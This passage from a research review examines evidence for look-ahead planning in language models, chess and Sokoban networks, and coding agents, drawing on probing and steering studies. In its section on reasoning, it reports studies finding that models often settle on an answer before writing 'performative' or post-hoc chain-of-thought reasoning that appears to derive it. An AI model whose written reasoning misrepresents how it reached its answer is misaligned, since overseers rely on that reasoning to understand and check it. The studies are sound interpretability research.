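A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B uses verbs to address this problem. One question was *There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?*, and the answer began *Now there*. Steering at the question mark towards an answer of 1 made the model write *is* in 93% of cases and *1* in 58%. Without steering, adding *is* to the prompt never led the model to write *1*. At least for this question, the steering vector must have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

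The result was much weaker across the test questions. Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the number in only 9% of cases. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb in 53% of cases but never the number, which suggests that the vector could affect the verb without changing the planned answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Gemma 3 27B can plan this way than that it does so regularly.

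*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* also examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had solved. The researchers could classify 24 of them, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. One task was to sort pairs of values by the second item, which the model did with the expression `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where the *1* selects the second item. Eight tokens before the *1*, when the model was about to write the comma before this expression, a feature at the word *sorted* already favoured *1*. Subtracting the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the *1* never appeared.

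The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It sometimes seemed to have competing plans. In one task, it had features for both the correct next part of a formula and a wrong alternative, and suppressing the features for the wrong alternative led it to the right answer. The researchers infer that instruction tuning improves how the model chooses between plans more than it creates the ability to plan.

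Some of the 13 cases may not be planning, however. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the researchers found a feature for the *2* in *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 at the word *find* in the opening instruction. That word apparently comes before the prompt names the kind of number to compute, so the activation there could not represent a plan for this formula. Subtracting the feature must have changed the program for some other reason. The researchers acknowledge that some features met both requirements even though only one of their ten most favoured tokens was related to the task.

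### Size, model family and method

The table compares what each study changed and whether the results go beyond looking back.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Effect on the later word | Evidence that earlier words lead up to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering at one token | Changes the rhyme in all models; newline effect pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Regeneration above chance in all models |
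| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Changing rhyme features at the end of the first line | New rhyme about 40% of the time at 8B and 14B | New line does not favour the new rhyme |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 0.6B to 70B | Patching the rhyme word or newline | Newline changes the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the time | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B; patching on Gemma 2 2B only | Steering features, then patching the newline | Patching gives the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without it | None found |
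| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma 2 2B | Subtracting features | No early effect in one poem; early effects in some code | Planning reported in 13 of 24 classified code tasks |

Differences in method explain much of the disagreement over whether models plan. Changing the rhyme word works in every model family, but it cannot distinguish planning from looking back at earlier text. Regeneration is a better test, but it supports only the claim that the words before a rhyme somewhat favour it. Hanna and Ameisen tested for a stronger effect, in which the new line makes the new rhyme more likely than the old line did, and didn't find it.

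Jacopin also questions whether the steering results from Maar and colleagues are comparable between models. Jacopin partially repeated the experiment on three of the 23 models and found that the length of the steering vector ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier can disturb one model much more than another. This is a reasonable concern, but activations also differ in size between models, so the vector's length alone does not measure the disturbance. Jacopin also used a fixed relative depth, while Maar and colleagues selected the best layer for each model. The objection does not affect the ordinary regeneration test, which involves no steering.

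The choice of method probably does not explain the difference at the newline. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering instead of patching, they again found a strong newline effect in Gemma 3 27B and none in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. In Gemma, the steered rhyme appeared in 85% to 95% of continuations across layers 30 to 40.

Model size matters within some families. Newline patching had no effect in Gemma 3 12B but a large effect in Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2, the effect is pronounced in the 9B model, but Jacopin's test did not detect it in the 2B model. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, yet its choice of rhyme does not depend on the newline. How Google built or trained the Gemma models probably matters too.

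Differences in how these models split text into tokens are unlikely to explain why only some of them show the effect. In Ma and Rui's prompts, Gemma treats the comma and newline at the end of a line as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and don't show the effect. Ma and Rui leave open which feature of the architecture or training is responsible.

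Gemma 3 27B is the closest open counterpart to Claude so far. Two research groups changed its rhymes by steering at the newline, and Maar and colleagues found that the resulting lines did about as well on the regeneration test as lines steered at the rhyme word. The model can also use the rhyme word directly. When Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to only one of the newline and the rhyme word, the model could still rhyme well, and it failed only when they blocked both. Its regeneration score was highest when it could use both, so the newline may help the model prepare the line even though it can rhyme without it.

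## How far ahead models plan while reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model may settle on its answer before it writes the first step, then write steps that appear to produce it. It may also plan the steps before it has worked out the answer, as someone counting a jar of coins knows what to do next but not what the total will be. Experiments on planned reasoning therefore need to distinguish planning the steps from settling on the answer.

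### Information shared between a prefix and later steps

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures how much a model's activations on its starting text, or prefix, have in common with its activations at later positions. The models are small and don't write out their reasoning, so the results show how far ahead a model can prepare without writing any.

A prefix produces too many activation values to compare directly, so the researchers compress them. An encoder network turns the prefix's activations, from every layer but the last, into a single vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. That entry's number is the prefix's code. A decoder reconstructs the original activations from the entry as closely as it can, which trains the encoder to keep what distinguishes one prefix from another. In one task, this reduces about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes.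 At each later position, another network assigns one of 64 codes to the last-layer activation, from which the model computes its next token.

The researchers then count how often each prefix code *a* occurs with each later code *b*, and calculate the mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose there are only two prefix codes and two later codes, all equally common, and the later code matches the prefix code 90% of the time. Each matching pair then has probability 0.45 and each mismatched pair 0.05, while unrelated codes would give every pair 0.25. The mutual information is

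2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

The mutual information would be 1 bit if the codes always matched and 0 if they were unrelated. If they match only 60% of the time at a later position, it falls to 0.03 bits. The researchers divide each value by the largest in the same experiment, so in this example the nearer position would score 1 and the later one about 0.05, even though a guess based on the prefix code would be right 60% of the time at the later position.

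The researchers warn that the values are only useful for comparisons within one experiment, because the number of codes caps the mutual information and compression discards some of the information in the activations. A score of 0.2 does not mean that the model has planned a fifth of its output. They also don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. When they tested the method on artificial data with a known amount of shared information, it ranked the cases correctly with every codebook size they tried.

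In sentences from an artificial grammar, the score fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. It fell just as quickly in a larger model with 300 million weights. Ordinary probes on that model clearly beat chance only for the next token.

The results were different for path-finding. The task resembles Bachmann and Nagarajan's, except that two separate paths reach the goal, while decoys of the same length lead elsewhere. With two nodes between start and goal, the prefix shared more information with the second than with the first, as it might if the model worked backwards from the goal. With four, the score stayed fairly high along the whole path.

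The researchers also tested whether the prefix held information about the correct path that the model did not write. They divided the information the prefix shared with that path by the information it shared with a decoy.

| Training | Accuracy, short paths | Unused path against decoy | Accuracy, long paths | Unused path against decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 92% | 7.60 | 60% | 1.45 |
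| Multi-token | 88% | 6.29 | 85% | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, so the prefix carried more information about the unused solution than about a wrong path. The training objective can determine whether a model learns to find paths, but the researchers found no consistent difference in planning between the two kinds of training. Multi-token prediction slightly slowed the decline in the grammar task and made the scores on long paths a little more even. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which probed for tokens up to 20 positions ahead, suggests that models trained with multi-token prediction may hold information useful only at short range.

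The high path-finding scores are weaker evidence of foresight than they look, because the model reads the same list of connections at every step. Its early and late activations could share information even if it chose each node only on reaching it. Two of the three main routes in the long graphs lead to the goal, so the 60% accuracy after next-token training is no better than choosing a route at random, though the model also had to avoid dead-end side branches. The comparison with decoys is more convincing, because the prompt also contains the decoy's nodes.

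For ordinary web text, the researchers instead measured which earlier activations shared information with the model's choice of the next token. Activations from the most recent 16 tokens and the last layers shared the most, but those from earlier text still shared an appreciable amount. This shows where the information behind a choice is, but not how far ahead the model plans when writing prose.

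### A short horizon in written reasoning

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examined models that do write out their reasoning. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes the activation *h* at one token of the reasoning and computes

*h̃* = GeLU((*h* + *e*(δ)) *A*) *B*

*P* = softmax(*h̃* *L*)

The matrix *A* reduces the activation to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and *B* expands the result to the activation's original size. The vector *e*(δ) specifies how many tokens ahead to predict. *L* is the model's output matrix, which stays fixed, so *P* gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With small changes, the same design predicts the final answer or the total length of the reasoning.

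Xu and colleagues used 12 tasks. Three need an explicit procedure: deciding whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times (Parity), deciding whether two points lie on the same loop (Cycle), and finding the last digit of a maximum sum (Subsum). Five are mathematical or logical problems, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. They expected the second model, whose reasoning was shorter and more decisive, to show about as much planning as the tasks allow.

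In Parity, the probe could predict the answer only after the model had counted the last digit. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both the specially trained model and Qwen3-32B, where guessing gives 0.5. After the last digit, that probability was 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The last digit was already in the prompt, so a model looking one digit ahead could have computed the answer earlier. In Cycle, the probe could predict the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

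This is good evidence that the models had not worked out the answer in advance, but it reveals little about whether they had planned the steps. The parity stays unknown until the last digit is counted, so a model could have planned the counting perfectly while a probe for the answer stays at 50%. The tests on upcoming tokens are more direct evidence about the steps. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five more than half the time, and accuracy generally declined up to the eighth. Accuracy held up better in Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. As with a model counting in twos, that may reflect the regularity of the text.

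Predictions of the total length were also unreliable on most tasks. They were good for Parity and Subsum, where the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which is already available to the model. They were poor for Cycle, where the length depends on a path the model has not yet traced. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes had some success with an easier target, predicting which tenth of its reasoning a model had reached, though they did less well on long traces. A model could represent its progress without having planned the remaining steps, since the text near the end of a solution differs from the text near the start.

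On some of the simpler tasks, a probe could partly predict the answer from the beginning. Its accuracy rose early on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a coarse "gist", because on almost every task the early predictions were right less often than the model's answers without reasoning. That comparison is not conclusive, since a probe at one position may miss information that the model can gather from several.

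Their early signal was still useful for cutting reasoning short. They had Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning, then made it answer immediately if the probe's confidence was above a threshold. With the stricter of two thresholds, this skipped the rest of the reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

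### Answers that precede the reasoning

Other experiments suggest that models sometimes start with an answer and then write reasoning to support it. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from an answer that a user had suggested for a maths problem. This resembles backward planning, but the model did not have to foresee the answer, because it was already in the prompt. The case therefore does not show how early a model settles on an answer of its own.

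Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*) looked for answers that models reach by themselves. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and recorded each model's activation just before it began reasoning. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model went on to answer *no* from the average for *yes*, then used the resulting direction to predict the model's answers to new questions. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B. The probe score is the chance that a random *yes* case ranks above a random *no* case, so guessing would score 0.5.

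| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted final answers best where reasoning improved accuracy least. Qwen 2.5 7B only partly fits this pattern, because the probe predicted its final answers on anachronisms almost perfectly even though reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 87%.

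Steering along the same direction flipped answers more often than steering in random directions of equal size. Sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new answer, as when the model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. But Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those in the answer. Their result therefore shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the activation before the reasoning had already determined the answer. A more direct test would change only that activation.

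They also altered the written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually did not need the written steps. Replacing it with mistaken reasoning had a larger effect. On anachronisms, it flipped more than half the answers in every model, even though this was one of the tasks where the probe had predicted the answer almost perfectly. The early answer therefore looks more like a default than a final decision, because the models often changed it when the reasoning supported a different answer.

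Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through the reasoning: using a probe that pools activations from all the reasoning so far, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and using a separate language model to check whether the text so far had reached an answer.

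On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the outside reader could identify an answer. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step onward. When asked what *New World Order* meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

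On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead began near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. The contrast between the tests was clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS, where the probe stayed further ahead of the written text even on the harder questions.

### The answer or the next word

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may succeed because the model is about to write the answer's name. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this with artificial puzzles that have several candidate answers. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the final answer 18% of the time, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

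They then looked at the token just before the model named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 97% of the time. Another, trained at the same positions to predict the final answer, was right 22% of the time, close to chance. Someone who probed only for the final answer at the end of the reasoning could easily mistake the model's preparation to write the next word for an early decision.

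In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues patched in the activation from just before the model named a different candidate. The next candidate the model named changed accordingly in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a patch.

Preparation for the next word cannot explain all the early answers, however. Han and colleagues used a pooled probe on Qwen3-8B as it answered MMLU questions, at points where the option the model was about to mention differed from its final answer. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. The probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the most common answer, and 40 points higher even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, so Han and colleagues could not say which difference had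 reversed the result.

Even when a model's activations support an early answer, the model may give a different one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites patching experiments in which activations from a chain of thought that ended in a wrong answer could still yield the right one.

### When the answer is within reach

Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. A probe may be able to read the answer before the reasoning starts if the model can find it while processing the question, but there is no answer to read if the model still has to compute intermediate results. This would reconcile the results on Parity with those on the MMLU question about *New World Order*. Without reasoning, the models in Xu and colleagues' experiments performed near chance on Parity, whereas DeepSeek-R1 may have already known what *New World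 Order* meant.

How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, and found that probes could generally read the answer to an MMLU question earlier in larger models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, probe accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A larger model's reasoning can therefore be performative on a question that a smaller model needs to reason through.

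Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the probes. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time, but Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance and that they had to pool information across tokens. Han and colleagues pooled only 64 tokens, in a 7-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning, their probe predicted the answer 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always choosing the most common answer letter. The 64-token window may have missed information about the answer, but Boppana and colleagues' probe on a model of that size also improved mainly towards the end.

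Most comparisons so far are between benchmarks, which differ in wording and subject as well as difficulty. Varying the difficulty of one task would be more informative, for example by giving the same model Parity problems with three, ten and fifty digits. If difficulty is the explanation, the answer should be readable at the prompt for the shortest lists and appear later as the lists get longer.

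### Plans on the page

A model that looks only one step ahead can still carry out a long plan if it writes down its progress. At each step in Parity, the model needs the count so far, its place in the list and the next digit. It can write down the count and read it back at the next step, so the same short look-ahead works for ten digits or a thousand, provided it makes no mistakes.

Writing out intermediate results is especially useful to a transformer because only tokens pass from its top layer back to the bottom. Once the model has written a result, later positions can attend to it from the first layer up and use the whole network to build on it. A short internal planning horizon therefore limits what the model can prepare between written steps, but not how long the whole plan can be.

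The model can store the route in the same way. Suppose it begins a problem by writing that it will find the area of a floor, then the number of tiles, then the cost. While it works out the area, its activations may contain nothing about the cost, because it can read the next step from the outline when it finishes. A probe on the activations during the area calculation would then measure a short horizon, much as Pochinkov and colleagues' decoder recovered little about a coming paragraph whose topic the prompt had already named.

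The gains from written reasoning are consistent with this. On the puzzles used by Han and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was right 18% of the time when it answered directly, which is chance, and 51% when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-4B reached 99% with reasoning, although the probe could not find the answer at the end of the prompt. These figures do not show whether the models benefited more from the written record or from the extra computation. Cox and colleagues found more direct evidence that models use the written reasoning. When they inserted mistaken reasoning, the answer often changed.

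Their method could also test whether a model follows a written plan. A researcher could let a model write an outline, swap two steps that can be done in either order, and check whether the later reasoning follows the new order. If it does, the outline has affected a step that may come thousands of tokens later, even if no single activation in between contains the plan.

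## Look-ahead in agents and game-playing networks

A network trained only to play a game produces no written reasoning, so any plan must be in its activations. Games also make plans easier to check. In a chess puzzle with a single winning line, researchers know which future moves to look for, whereas an essay can continue in many acceptable ways. Experiments on games have therefore produced some of the clearest evidence that a network can represent events many steps ahead and use those representations. The evidence about language models acting as agents is weaker because it comes mostly from probes.

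### Two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program that tries out possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It reads one board position and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it is rated above 2600 on Lichess, a chess website.

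To find positions that simple rules of thumb would not solve, Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of play. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who misses the rook move.

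The researchers patched activations one square at a time to test whether Leela uses the later move when choosing the first. They took the replacement activations from a version of the position with one small change, chosen to strongly affect Leela's choice of move but have little effect on the weaker network's. In layer 10, replacing the activation on the square where the third move lands (h4 in this example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activation on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

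One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, blocking this connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Blocking the head's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect. Leela also has heads that connect squares a particular type of piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece making that move, such as the rook heads for a rook. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to represent some of the consequences of the third move as well as the move itself.

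Jenner and colleagues could also read the third move with a probe. The probe takes the landing square of the first move, *t*₁, from Leela's output, and estimates the probability that the third move lands on square *y*:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of [*h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c*]

Here *h*(*y*) is the activation on square *y*, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned in training. After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the original probe was not just working out the move from the arrangement of the pieces. But the 92% applies only to difficult puzzles that have one best line and that Leela solved. In a quiet position with several good moves, there may be no particular third move to find.

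Leela's look-ahead differs from a planned rhyme in that the network processes each position from scratch, so its representation of the rook move no longer exists when it is time to play that move. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, this is backward planning without forward planning. The later move helps determine the earlier one, but the network has to find the later move again.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and did not examine whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies strongly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reruns the tests by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", and argues that learned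 priors can override look-ahead. Look-ahead distances measured on puzzles that Leela solves are therefore a poor guide to how often look-ahead determines its move.

### Square-by-square plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. Two research groups studied how a small network called a DRC plays the game. The DRC has three layers of memory cells, arranged in a grid that matches the board, and updates them three times before each action. It learned to play by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. Unlike Leela, it keeps its memory from one action to the next, so it could form a plan early and follow it.

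In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues guessed that DRC would store its plan as facts about individual squares. For each square, one concept gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be *never*. The probes for a square read only the 32 numbers at the matching place in one layer of memory. They did far better than probes that read the board itself, and adding the eight surrounding squares barely improved them. The predicted directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually joined into routes from boxes to targets.

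Bush and colleagues also watched a plan develop in some handmade levels, where one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent reached that rate only when made to wait three steps before acting. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor during the wait. Once the route reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way.

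To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for *never* to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. When the routes were for the agent itself, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the intervention worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. This is strong causal evidence that the agent uses the plans, but it does not show how long a changed plan would last by itself, because the researchers added the *never* vectors again at every step.

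Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on levels that the agent cannot solve by always taking the nearest gain. They changed the activation *h* by the smallest amount that raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen value α:

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) max(0, α − *h* · *p*)

where *p* is the probe's weight vector for that direction. The table compares how well four of their probes predicted the future with how often the agent acted as intended after the intervention. The last column counts a success if any one of the alternatives they tried had worked.

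| What the probe predicts | F1 | Intended action, average | Intended action, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 5% | 13% |

The 7% for the agent's own direction is far below the success rates above 90% in the experiment by Bush and colleagues, possibly because the interventions were very different. Bush and colleagues suppressed a whole route in levels they had designed to offer an alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square that the agent or box currently occupied, and they suspect that the other squares still held information contradicting the new direction. If so, the plan is spread over many squares, and editing one of them usually fails to replace it.

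The agent can also change its plan partway through a level. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing it towards a worse plan, it usually found and followed a better one. Bush and colleagues saw similar revisions when they placed a wall across a planned route during a level. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan only some of the time. They suspect it treats some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives.

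The two groups disagree about how the agent forms its plans. Bush and colleagues describe a process that resembles searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of how good each competing plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by comparing plans. Both accounts are compatible with the evidence that the agent represents a route and follows it.

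### Asking for a plan in the right format

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, their probe for box directions predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. This is much further than any distance researchers have demonstrated inside a language model. But the figure depends on how they asked the question. They define a plan as causally represented if a simple model *m* can extract each future action,

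*a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ)

and if changing *z*ₜ changes the actions to match. Here *z*ₜ is the network's present memory, and *s*ₖ is the state of the game at the later step *k*. The probe therefore gets help, since someone has to specify where the box will be before the probe can say which way it will go next. It reads instructions attached to places on the board, and these instructions have no dates.

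To predict the action 50 steps from now, a probe would instead have to start at the agent's current square, follow the arrows from square to square and count the steps, including the walks between pushes. That computation is too long for a linear probe, so the probe could fail even if the entire solution were in the network's memory. A researcher who tried only this kind of probe might conclude that the agent plans only a few steps ahead.

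The choice of concept matters just as much. If Taufeeque and colleagues had tested only the next target, they would have found a mediocre prediction with almost no effect on behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later analysis of a Sokoban network, found that some channels in the network's memory predict movements well for up to 10 steps. Others predict actions beyond 10 steps, up to the end of the episode, and separate the routes of boxes that will cross the same squares at different times. A probe that read only the first kind of channel would give a horizon of about 10 steps, even though the network holds information about much later steps.

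A failed probe in these experiments therefore gives little reason to think that the plan extends no further than the probe can predict. The same is true of language models, where researchers have no board to suggest how a plan might be represented. Ma and Rui's probes did no better than token frequencies eight tokens ahead in ordinary prose, but they were tested on predicting the exact word at a fixed distance. A model might instead represent a plan to mention a grant when the text turns to costs. A probe for the token 200 positions ahead could miss this plan completely, because the plan is tied to a topic rather than a position.

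### A language model in a grid world

A grid world keeps some of the advantages of a game but lets researchers study a language model instead of a specialised network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, so the researchers could calculate the best moves and compare them with the model's choices.

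The agent chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and had more walls. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it had planned a trip to the key or had just drifted towards it, which is one reason to examine the activations.

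Arghal and colleagues probed the model before and after it wrote its reasoning for a move. They recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, although this required non-linear probes. They also decoded sequences of several planned moves. The activations held more of the spatial layout and the longer plans before the reasoning, and more about the next move after it. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the recovered map and plans.

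The shift towards the next move is expected after the reasoning, when the model is about to write that move. Arghal and colleagues note that the model's probability for its chosen move approaches 1 at this point. Han and colleagues found a similar focus on the next item in written puzzles. The agent may still be pursuing a longer route even if a probe finds only the next move, since the later moves may be in its written reasoning. The measured horizon depends partly on when researchers record the activation.

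The longer plans decoded before the reasoning need similar care. If the agent is in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right, most good routes begin with moves to the right and down. A non-linear probe could predict several moves from these two positions alone, even if the model had not chosen a route. The decoded sequence would be better evidence of a plan if it matched the agent's actual detours around walls more closely than a prediction based only on the positions. Agreement between decoded plans and behaviour is still only correlational evidence, whereas the interventions in Sokoban made the agent take another route.

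### Predicting the outcome of later edits

A coding agent's setting is much harder to analyse than a grid because the agent sees only the files it opens, it changes the program as it works, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of edits that would solve the task. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested whether an agent's activations predict how well its program will work many steps later.

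The study used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, with mini-swe-agent, software that lets a model read files, edit them and run tests. The tasks were real software problems, 500 from SWE-Bench-Verified and 731 from SWE-Bench-Pro. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. A step is one response from the model and the output of the tool it used. There were 22,714 attempts, or trajectories, with medians of 52 steps and 36,000 tokens.

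After every edit, Silva and colleagues saved the program and checked four properties:

| Property | The label is *yes* if |
|---|---|
| Well-formedness | the program parses or compiles |
| Full correctness | it passes the benchmark's tests |
| Partial correctness | it fails fewer tests than the original program |
| Regression | it fails a test that the original program passed |

They recorded the model's activations at every fifth token it generated, 22.4 million in all, and trained linear probes at five layers. Like Cox and colleagues, they measured the probes by AUC, a ranking score on which guessing gives 0.5.

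When predicting whether the current program was fully correct, the best probes reached an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen3.6 and 0.73 in Laguna. The best probes for partial correctness reached 0.84 and 0.72, and the best for regression reached 0.79 and 0.75. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Probes for well-formedness stayed below 0.6 on SWE-Bench-Verified, where more than 92% of the programs parsed and there were few failures to learn from. On SWE-Bench-Pro, where failures were common, well-formedness probes reached 0.78. The activations therefore contain information about the state of the program, but some of it may come from text the agent has just read, such as a report that the tests passed.

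Silva and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each distance *k* to predict the label *k* steps later. The results below are approximate values for full correctness in Laguna, using the best layer. The values for the current program differ slightly from those above because the test set was different.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
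| After the curve flattens, up to 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The curves had a similar shape in Qwen3.6. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent the outcome of future edits up to roughly 25 steps before making them, a distance they call the latent programming horizon.

### Whether 25 steps is a horizon

The 25-step figure marks roughly where the curve flattens, not where prediction stops working. On SWE-Bench-Pro, the AUC stays near 0.60 out to 50 steps. On SWE-Bench-Verified, it falls to 0.55 at 25 steps and then settles at 0.52, so close to chance that the difference might depend on which tasks were in the test set. Because the signal is about as strong 50 steps ahead as 30, it is unlikely to concern any particular edit.

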